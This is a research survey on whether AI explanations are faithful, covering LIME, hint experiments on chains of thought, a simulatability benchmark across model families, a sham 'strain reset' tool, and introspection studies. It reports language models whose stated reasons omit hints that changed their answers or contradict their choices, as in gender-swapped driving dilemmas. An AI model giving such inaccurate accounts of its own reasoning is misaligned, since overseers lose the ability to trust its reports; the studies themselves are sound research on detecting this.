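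An explanation from LIME does not change how the model it describes behaves. The formula may give weight to a prisoner's broken release conditions, but the network's output for the next prisoner will be the same as it would have been without the formula. A chatbot's explanation becomes part of the text the chatbot processes, so it can influence later answers in the same conversation, but ordinarily not answers to other users. This matters because people often want to use the reason for a decision to predict how an authority will treat similar cases. An authority can partly compensate by publishing the factors its system is supposed to use and regularly testing whether the decisions follow them.

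### One error in many decisions

A single program can also repeat one mistake in every place that uses it. Suppose that parole officers and a network each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the prisoners who deserve release. If the officers' errors are independent, a deserving prisoner who gets a second hearing with a different officer has a 1 in 400 chance of being refused both times. Running the same network again on the same file would produce the same answer. Neither average accuracy nor an account that perfectly predicts the network's decisions reveals this difference.

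Human errors are correlated too. Shoppers who had never met tended to choose the stockings on the right, and a prejudice can affect every officer in a prison service. A program's consistency even has an advantage, because an investigator can run the program on thousands of altered files and correct all its future decisions at once. Nobody can do this with a judge, who will remember the earlier files and may guess the purpose of the test. A widely used system can repeat the same error in many decisions, which is therefore a good reason to test it more thoroughly than any one official. This repetition is also a reason to examine the mechanism when testers can't anticipate the conditions in which the system will fail, as with Thompson's circuit.

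Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022). They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they apply the argument to automated transport. A car accident illustrates why someone might want this. If a driver hits a cyclist and says that she didn't see him, investigators may have to accept her explanation, since they cannot examine what happened in her brain. The comparable explanation for a self-driving car, that it did not detect the cyclist, would be inadequate, because the same software may be driving thousands of other cars and its makers can change it once they know what went wrong.

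Zerilli could accept this example, since he already allows that repairing a malfunction takes a deeper explanation. The harder disagreement is about what an authority owes someone who wants to challenge a decision, such as a prisoner refused parole. We accept brief explanations from officials partly because little more is available. We can't rerun a hearing with only the prisoner's accent changed to see whether the judge decides differently. But an authority that uses a network can rerun the prisoner's file with one entry changed, often with almost no effort, and the fact that a human official couldn't do the same is not a good enough reason to refuse.

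## Plausible, predictive and faithful explanations

An authority can test the explanation it gave a prisoner by changing one entry in his file, running it through the network again, and checking whether the explanation predicts the new result. A correct prediction is evidence that the explanation fits how the network behaves, but much weaker evidence that it describes how the network reaches its answers. An explanation that is wrong about both may still convince the prisoner.

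### Three standards for an account

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true. Researchers can measure it by asking people. Behavioural faithfulness is how well an explanation fits and predicts what the system does across related cases. Researchers can measure it by comparing predictions with the system's behaviour. Process faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes the steps or causes inside the system that produced the behaviour. To measure it, researchers have to examine or alter the process itself.

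Papers often call explanations "faithful" without specifying which kind of faithfulness they mean. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction (process faithfulness). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs (behavioural faithfulness). *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) requires a model's report about itself to stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Two papers can therefore agree on the facts but reach opposite conclusions about whether a model's explanations are faithful.

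An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate quality, and an imaginary case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. A program highlights the words that supposedly determined a model's answer, but it actually picks random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't show what the model used, yet users would make better decisions with this program because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible.

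Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell by reading it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers also should not score explanations against ones that people wrote for the correct answer, since a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake. In their view, the worst case may be that a judge reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prisoner's risk score and believes it reflects the model's reasoning.

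### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which an explanation meets some of the three standards but not others. The company's researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models, influenced its answer when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that one path estimated the sum while another, working in parallel, determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which the pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries the 1.

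A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the sum. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum is 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the same answer, so the estimate can be off by up to four in either direction.

The model's account of carrying is very plausible, because it is how most people would explain the sum. It is also behaviourally faithful wherever the model adds correctly, since the school method gives the same answers. Its process faithfulness is poor. The model does work out the last digit exactly, as the account says, but the rest of the procedure described is not the one the researchers found.

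The difference would matter when the model makes a mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry answers 85, and can make this mistake only in sums that require carrying. If the model's estimate were too high by more than five, it would answer 105, and the same kind of error could occur in 32 + 51, which requires none. Someone who believed the account of carrying would look for errors only in sums that require it, and could miss errors in the others.

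A simpler network shows how rare such errors can be. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes how Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a small network to add five-digit numbers. It failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a 1 carried from the last column passes through all the others. Only about 1 in 22,000 random pairs produces such a carry, so a tester who tried 1,000 random pairs would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing none, and could easily conclude that the network used the school method.

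Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools themselves may have produced some of what it shows. The tracing is therefore better evidence that the parallel paths exist than that nothing else contributes to the answer. The company suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. If so, even an accurate explanation might have matched the process only by coincidence, and would have lacked what this report calls grounding.

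### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually can't compare an explanation with a known process, so they test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rely on three assumptions, which they describe without necessarily endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, an explanation method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if following it leads to different decisions from the model's. The addition case counts against the assumption, because a program that carries digits and a model that uses parallel paths can give the same sums. A method that correctly described both processes would give different explanations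 and so be judged unfaithful.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method should then give similar explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. This is often reasonable, but a small change in the input can trigger a different rule. A network might class a 21-year-old prisoner as high-risk because of his record, and an otherwise identical 22-year-old as high-risk because of both his record and his age.

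The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Explanations that highlight words rely on it. Researchers test these explanations by deleting the highlighted words to see whether the decision changes, or by keeping only those words to see whether it stays the same. But parts of an input often overlap, as the patches of the dog photograph did in Sokol and Flach's test of LIME. If a critic calls a film's acting superb and its script excellent, deleting either adjective from the review may leave the model's decision unchanged, even though the decision depends on the two together.

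Tests based on these assumptions are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than that it is faithful. One counterexample is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful might require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail eventually, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies the process it describes. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. Measuring these differences would help the prisoners convicted abroad in the earlier example, because a high average doesn't show that a method is faithful in cases like theirs.

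They would apply the same tests to models called inherently interpretable. Some networks calculate attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and researchers once treated these weights as a built-in explanation. Later experiments cast doubt on that. This concern applies less to Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrests, because the list is the entire model and a reader can work through it by hand.

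### Random variation in answers

These assumptions are even harder to apply to language models. The program that runs a model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that explanations also vary between runs. Taken literally, the model assumption would imply that whenever two runs give different answers, the same model reasoned differently in each.

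If a model answers "yes" to a question 80 per cent of the time and "no" 20 per cent, two runs will disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A researcher who runs the model once, deletes a word and runs it again may therefore see the answer change even if the word has no effect. An explanation that correctly left the word out would then look unfaithful.

The prediction assumption has a related problem. Changes people hardly notice, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer, so inputs that look alike to a researcher may not be alike for the model. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer being explained. On the linearity assumption, Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may keep classifying a text as positive after someone deletes every word that expresses an opinion, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

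These are good reasons not to trust a single run, but researchers can solve much of the problem by repeating the test. If the model answers "yes" in 800 of 1,000 runs with the word and 790 of 1,000 without it, the word probably has little effect. If it answers "yes" in only 300 runs without the word, an explanation that omits the word leaves out something important. Repetition does not help when deleting the word makes the text so unnatural that the model behaves in ways it never would with ordinary text.

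### Hints and altered chains of thought

A researcher can avoid some of these difficulties by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using either worked examples in which the correct option was always (A) or a suggested answer in the question. The models shifted towards the favoured answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The chains of thought almost never mentioned the influence and instead gave other arguments for the favoured answer.

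Those models are now several generations old. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length before answering. Some hints attributed an answer to a professor, and others hid it in data attached to the question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent. The researchers corrected these figures for answers that would have changed at random.

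This is strong evidence of a specific failure. The researchers know that the hint made a difference because they compared answers with and without it, and a reader who relied on the chain of thought would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. But the percentages do not measure how many chains of thought are unfaithful in ordinary use, because they cover only the hints that researchers planted and the questions on which those hints worked. A chain of thought can also mention a hint and still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer.

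Mayne and colleagues describe a further limitation, which they call the vanishing signal problem. Newer models increasingly ignore such hints. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to acknowledge, so the test gives less information as models improve, even if their explanations get no better.

Other experiments alter the chain of thought itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased them, or replaced them with meaningless filler. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by writing that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42. A researcher changes 42 to 45 and lets the model continue. If it answers 105, its answer depended on that written step. If it still answers 102, it may have calculated the answer another way or corrected the error.

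Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their chain of thought for some tasks and almost ignored it for others. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less. Unlike a hint test, these tests can show that the written steps affect the answer, but they do not show that the steps are complete. A model could depend on every line of a calculation and still have chosen its method because of a hint it never mentioned.

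### Measuring how much an explanation helps prediction

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints and altered chains. They ask whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to another question, as Zerilli's argument requires. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five other or overlapping models as the observers, which they call predictors. The procedure has four steps:

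1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, in most cases one that differs in no more than two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.
3. Each predictor sees the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicts the model's second answer. It makes one prediction without the model's explanation and one with it.
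4. The model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets concern medical conditions, and the others cover income, staff leaving a company, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each question has two possible answers. For most datasets, both questions in a pair come from existing records, which avoids impossible combinations such as a young prisoner with a 20-year criminal record. The researchers generated the driving dilemmas themselves.

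The measure they propose is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' average accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. The predictors were originally wrong about 30 per cent of pairs, and the explanations reduced their errors by three-tenths. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 means that the explanations made no difference overall, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

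Each of the 18 models gave explanations that helped on average. The gains ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 per cent for a small Gemma model. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the percentage of pairs that all five predictors got wrong when given the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
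|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models. The Qwen models' explanations for users were more helpful than their chains of thought, which were more than five times as long.

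Random variation, the problem that concerns Herrewijnen and colleagues, explains some of the remaining errors but not most of them, at least for the two models tested. The researchers asked each model the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always chose the model's most common answer. Its gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, far above the roughly 35 per cent that the explanations achieved.

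Some of the gain came from cases where a model gave the same answer to both questions. In these cases, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without the explanation, and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with it. Simply telling the predictors to expect the same answer might have corrected some of these errors too. The two most accurate predictors also gained less from the explanations, reducing their errors by a little under a quarter, compared with about a third for the other three.

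NSG measures behavioural faithfulness, so it would not detect the problem with Claude's account of addition. A predictor who knows arithmetic already expects the model to answer 95, so an explanation cannot improve the prediction, whether it describes carrying or parallel paths. The score also does not depend on whether the model answers correctly. GPT-5.2 was correct on only about 67 per cent of the questions with known answers, and an explanation that helps someone predict its mistakes counts as a success.

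### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if the explanation had nothing to do with the model in question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
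|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined recently, while Sonnet's emphasised low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. A second question described an employee with a higher degree who had been there longer. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read its own explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's.

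But an outside explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's study of the job applicant succeeded in a similar way. The predictors seem to have learned mostly what a capable model would usually treat as important in such a case.

The comparison by Mayne and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that self-explanations contain information an observer could not derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The outside models were explaining their own answers, and were linked to the model in question only by one matching answer. A stricter test, like the one Morris and colleagues used with people, would let an outside model study a long record of another model's answers before explaining a new one.

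### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. If each predictor had been wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would have been wrong in only about 3 cases in 10,000, so something was leading them to make the same mistakes.

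The explanation may not have caused these errors. The definition does not require any predictor to have been right without it, and in some cases the model may have done something nobody would have expected. Suppose all five predictors are wrong about 7 pairs in 100 after reading the explanations, but were already all wrong about 5 of those pairs. Then the explanations turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one in only 2 pairs. An explanation that fails to prepare a reader for surprising behavior is still a poor one, but it does less harm than one that leads a reader to abandon a correct prediction.

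On the driving dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the predictors less accurate. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 per cent, which means its explanations increased the predictors' errors by almost a third.

One of these dilemmas involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing the road against a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude's explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures that harm people, and GPT-5.2's was that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and women, both models chose to swerve and kill the men.

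Anyone who believed the stated principles would have predicted that the car would continue in both versions. The models may have been protecting women, but one answer to each version cannot establish that. The choice might also be close to random, and in another dilemma GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary. Finding out would require putting both versions to each model many times. In either case, the stated principles are a poor guide to the models' behaviour.

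In a similar case, Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing her occupation. It gave the opposite answer for a black, divorced woman whose description was otherwise the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but we cannot tell which of them made the difference because both changed at once. Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but they were roughly one and a half times as common when education changed. The researchers infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information, rather than hiding bias.

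### From small changes to open-ended tasks

These results come from conditions that make prediction easier. The models chose between two answers, the questions listed every relevant feature, and usually only one or two features changed. The instructions also asked each model to list the factors that had mattered most. Morris and colleagues' participants had similar advantages when they reported how they chose homes.

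Explanations from Qwen 3 32B helped less when Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five features to differ rather than one. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the driving dilemmas. The researchers also tested short written scenarios about social stereotypes, using a language model to create the altered versions. The gain was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 per cent for each in the main study. The topic may be responsible as well as the format, since the driving dilemmas also raise social questions and produced low scores.

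Explanations are even harder to test on longer tasks. If a model explains why it organised a report or a computer program in a certain way, it is unclear which changes to the request would count as small, or which differences in the result would contradict the explanation. Mayne and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They did not test models with a reason to conceal how they decide, and they warn that an average result may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

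### Self-reports that change with irrelevant wording

In an experiment by Szeider, models' reports of their own state were much less reliable. Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. They were not told that the task was impossible. With every action, a model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning its processing to a neutral baseline. The tool did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete.

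After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to completing the task. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the others. Models may have used the tool when their ratings were unusually high, in which case the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. To allow for this, other runs offered a tool that only checked the system's status, and ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 points after its use. This comparison makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the models chose when to use both tools and used the status tool less often.

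In a further version, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding and to ignore any language about strain. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell after the models used the tool. Claude never used it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison. This version is the most telling because a rating of strain need not track progress unless the instructions require it.

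The drop has two possible interpretations. The models may have produced ratings that fit the story of a successful reset, with no corresponding change inside them. Or the description may have changed their internal processing, and the ratings may have accurately reflected that change, as when a patient feels less pain after taking a sugar pill and correctly says so. Szeider points out that behaviour alone cannot show which interpretation is right, but that either way the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

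This does not contradict the finding that explanations help predict decisions. A model might accurately describe which facts about a patient affected its diagnosis and still give ratings of strain that depend on the wording of a tool. A researcher could test the model's stated reasons in the same way, by adding an irrelevant message, such as a notice that calibration is complete, to a question about heart disease. If the diagnosis stayed the same over many runs but the stated reasons changed, at least some of those reasons would be doubtful.

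### Judging an explanation as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues think existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, and that researchers should also ask whether an explanation helps people make good decisions. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument. A model might list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records.

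Their criticisms do not apply equally to the studies described here. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of random variation, and most of their questions came from existing records rather than artificial edits. The criticism about sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because they tested it only by rephrasing the instructions for one model on three datasets. They found no significant effect on the gain.

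Treating explanations as arguments works when the reader can assess the argument herself. If a model's explanation is that a patient's test result is inconsistent with a diagnosis, the doctor can look up the result, even if the model did not use it. But whether the model used it matters if she wants to know whether the model will miss the same inconsistency in her next patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal does not remove the need for tests of faithfulness. For the doctor's purpose, the most relevant test would change the test result in the records of patients like hers and keep the rest of each record the same.

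## Whether a self-explanation comes from the process it describes

A doctor can find out whether a model's explanations predict its diagnoses by changing test results in the patient records it reads. This does not tell her how the model arrived at the explanations. It may have drawn on whatever produced the diagnosis, or it may have given the reasons that doctors usually give. As long as the model diagnoses the way most doctors would, she will read the same explanation in either case.

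### Grounding

A self-explanation is grounded if the process it describes caused it. An explanation can be true without being grounded. Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's income, and its explanation gives income as the main reason. The model may have produced that explanation only because its training data included thousands of articles in which lenders care about income. In that case, if the bank retrained the model to ignore income and use the applicant's postcode, the explanation would still give income as the main reason, whereas a grounded explanation would change.

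The same doubt applies to people. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, people who read about a job applicant correctly reported how the applicant's good grades affected their judgment. Outsiders guessed the effect just as accurately, so even the readers' correct reports may have been guesses.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and grounded. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because its developers trained it to say so. Lindsey also requires that what the model reports affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written. A model that has just written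 three paragraphs about the sea can infer from them, as any other reader could, that it is preoccupied with the sea.

An explanation can be grounded in the process it describes and still be inaccurate, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still responds to the temperature. A model's explanation could depend on the weight the model gave to income and still exaggerate that weight, or leave out the postcode.

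### Privileged access

A person normally knows that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from her behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. The idea needs a more careful definition for a machine, because an outsider with a copy of the network and unlimited computing power could work out anything about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model as introspecting if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses the same amount of computing or less.

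To test whether a self-explanation comes from the process it describes, researchers need to compare the model with an outside predictor that is about as capable and has the same information, including the question and any record of earlier answers. If the predictor does equally well, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with explanations from other models did not meet this standard.

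Some apparent cases of introspection fail the test. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition that does not require privileged access. One of their examples is a model inferring from a passage it has written whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each fragment of text. But Song and colleagues found that models were no better at inferring their own temperature than that of other models. The temperature affects the report only through the text, which anyone can read.

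*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar weakness in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. That team recorded a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text, for sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They divided the sentences into two groups by their activations, showed the model some examples from each group, and asked it to classify new sentences. The model did this well, which seemed to show that it had access to its activations. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before any processing by the network, and these did as well as the model or better. When they used activation patterns unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

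An earlier experiment holds up better. Felix Binder and colleagues reported in *Looking Inward* (2024) that a model trained to predict its own answers did so better than a second model trained on the same answers. Common knowledge cannot explain the gap, because both models had it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the different objection that a model may predict itself best simply because the second model learned from different data or learns in a different way. A very similar model might then predict the answers as well as the model itself. This would count against privileged access, but it would also suggest that the predictions come from the machinery that produces the answers, which similar models share. As Singh and colleagues note, the model may succeed by running through the question as if it were answering it, much as someone can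 predict which film he would choose by imagining the choice.

### Hidden preferences

A simpler way to rule out common knowledge is to give a model preferences that nobody could guess. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to weigh the features of various options in randomly chosen ways, and found that the models could then report the weights accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau used the same design to examine what happens inside the network. Their procedure has four steps:

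1. The researchers make up 100 pairings of a character with a kind of product, such as Gregor Samsa with washing machines or Prometheus with hotels. For each, a program picks five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute. A hotel's attributes are its distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise level and age.
2. They train a language model to choose between two products as the character would. The training data contain the choices but never the weights.
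3. They calculate which weights best fit the choices that the trained model makes.
4. In a separate conversation, they ask the model how heavily it weighed each attribute, and average its answers over 24 such requests.

The value of a product to a character is

U = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of attribute i, xᵢ is the product's value for it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. Suppose Prometheus gives room size a weight of 100 and noise a weight of 60, and ignores everything else. Hotel A is 0.6 of the way up the range for size and 0.2 for noise, so it scores 60 + 12 = 72. Hotel B is at 0.5 and 0.8, so it scores 50 + 48 = 98, and he chooses it. Someone who assumed that he dislikes noise would expect him to choose A and would describe his preferences wrongly.

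The model cannot infer its preferences from its earlier choices either, because each conversation starts afresh. The researchers use "faithfulness" for the correlation between the weights the model reports and the weights that fit its choices, so the term here refers to behavioural faithfulness.

The main experiment used Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and compared two versions that the researchers saved at different points in training.

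| Version | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe the criteria it was using. Its descriptions then became accurate although nobody had trained it to give them. This delay largely disappeared in a single run in which the researchers let the same versions of the model write out their reasoning before answering, and a model from the Gemma family did not show it.

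Accurate reporting also depended on model size. Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In two of the smaller models, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and the researchers cannot explain why. Before this training, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Anyone testing only ordinary preferences could have mistaken this match for self-knowledge.

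Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened. The model in the later experiment may also have been doing this, since it had not yet made the choice it described. Stored knowledge can still be grounded if the model uses the same stored preference when it chooses. The researchers had to examine the model's internals to find out whether it does.

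### The location of a preference in the network

Atkinson and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to every layer, so whatever the model learned about the characters was in the adapter. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and checked how closely the choices and reports still matched the intended preferences. In the version that reported accurately, the match broke down five or six layers earlier than in the other version, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the network.

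They then controlled the location by choosing which layers to train. A Qwen model with 40 layers did not report accurately when they trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, it chose well and its reports were much better. Training only later layers did not have this effect, so the improvement was not just due to training fewer weights.

The researchers hypothesize that the network already has parts that can put a preference into words, and that these parts can use only information from earlier layers. For example, a signal that first appears in layer 49 cannot affect a calculation in layer 38. This would explain why accurate reports need preferences to be stored in early layers, but not why preferences move to those layers during training.

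### Comparing choices with reports

If choices and reports use the same stored preference, they should depend on the same parts of the network. To test this, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data through a further small adapter, but one started from the earlier version and the other from the later version. All 64 chose well. The correlation between reports and choices was above 0.9 for models built on the later version and below 0.3 for the others.

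The obvious way to find out which parts matter is to switch each one on separately and see how the output changes, but this takes a very large number of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researchers turned the new adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step they used calculus, as training does, to estimate how much each part was contributing to the change in the output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of scores with the formula

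similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching scores, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows in space. Take an adapter with three parts whose scores for choosing are 3, 1 and 0. If its scores for reporting are 3, 0 and 1, the similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is 1/10 = 0.1.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most were in layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the others, the most important layer was 38 for reports but 49 for choices.

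Because these scores are estimates, the researchers also ran a direct test. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the new adapter, and gave the model the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

These results are good evidence that the accurate reports in this experiment are grounded. If the models had learned to choose and to describe their choices separately, we would not expect the two skills to share so many parts. However, every accurate model started from the later version and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so some of the difference in similarity could come from another effect of the extra training. Comparing the 100 characters within the earlier version avoids this problem. Among them, similarity did rise with the accuracy of the reports,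 but the correlation was only 0.197, and its confidence interval (0.006 to 0.375) barely excludes zero.

The method also cannot settle individual cases, because scores for the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues do not treat low similarity as strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. A model with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded. The preferences were also very simple, with five numbers that add up. A shared preference can make a model's report that noise counted for 60 both true and grounded, but it does not show that the model could describe how it combined noise with the rest, let alone how it diagnosed a patient. The researchers have tested only adapters, and mostly in one family of models.

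### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

If a model's explanations are grounded, they should change when its behaviour does. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes such a case, which Guo, Ruis and colleagues came across while training models to explain themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer, and if so, to what. Before this training, it got only 14 to 18 per cent of these explanations right, even after seeing examples.

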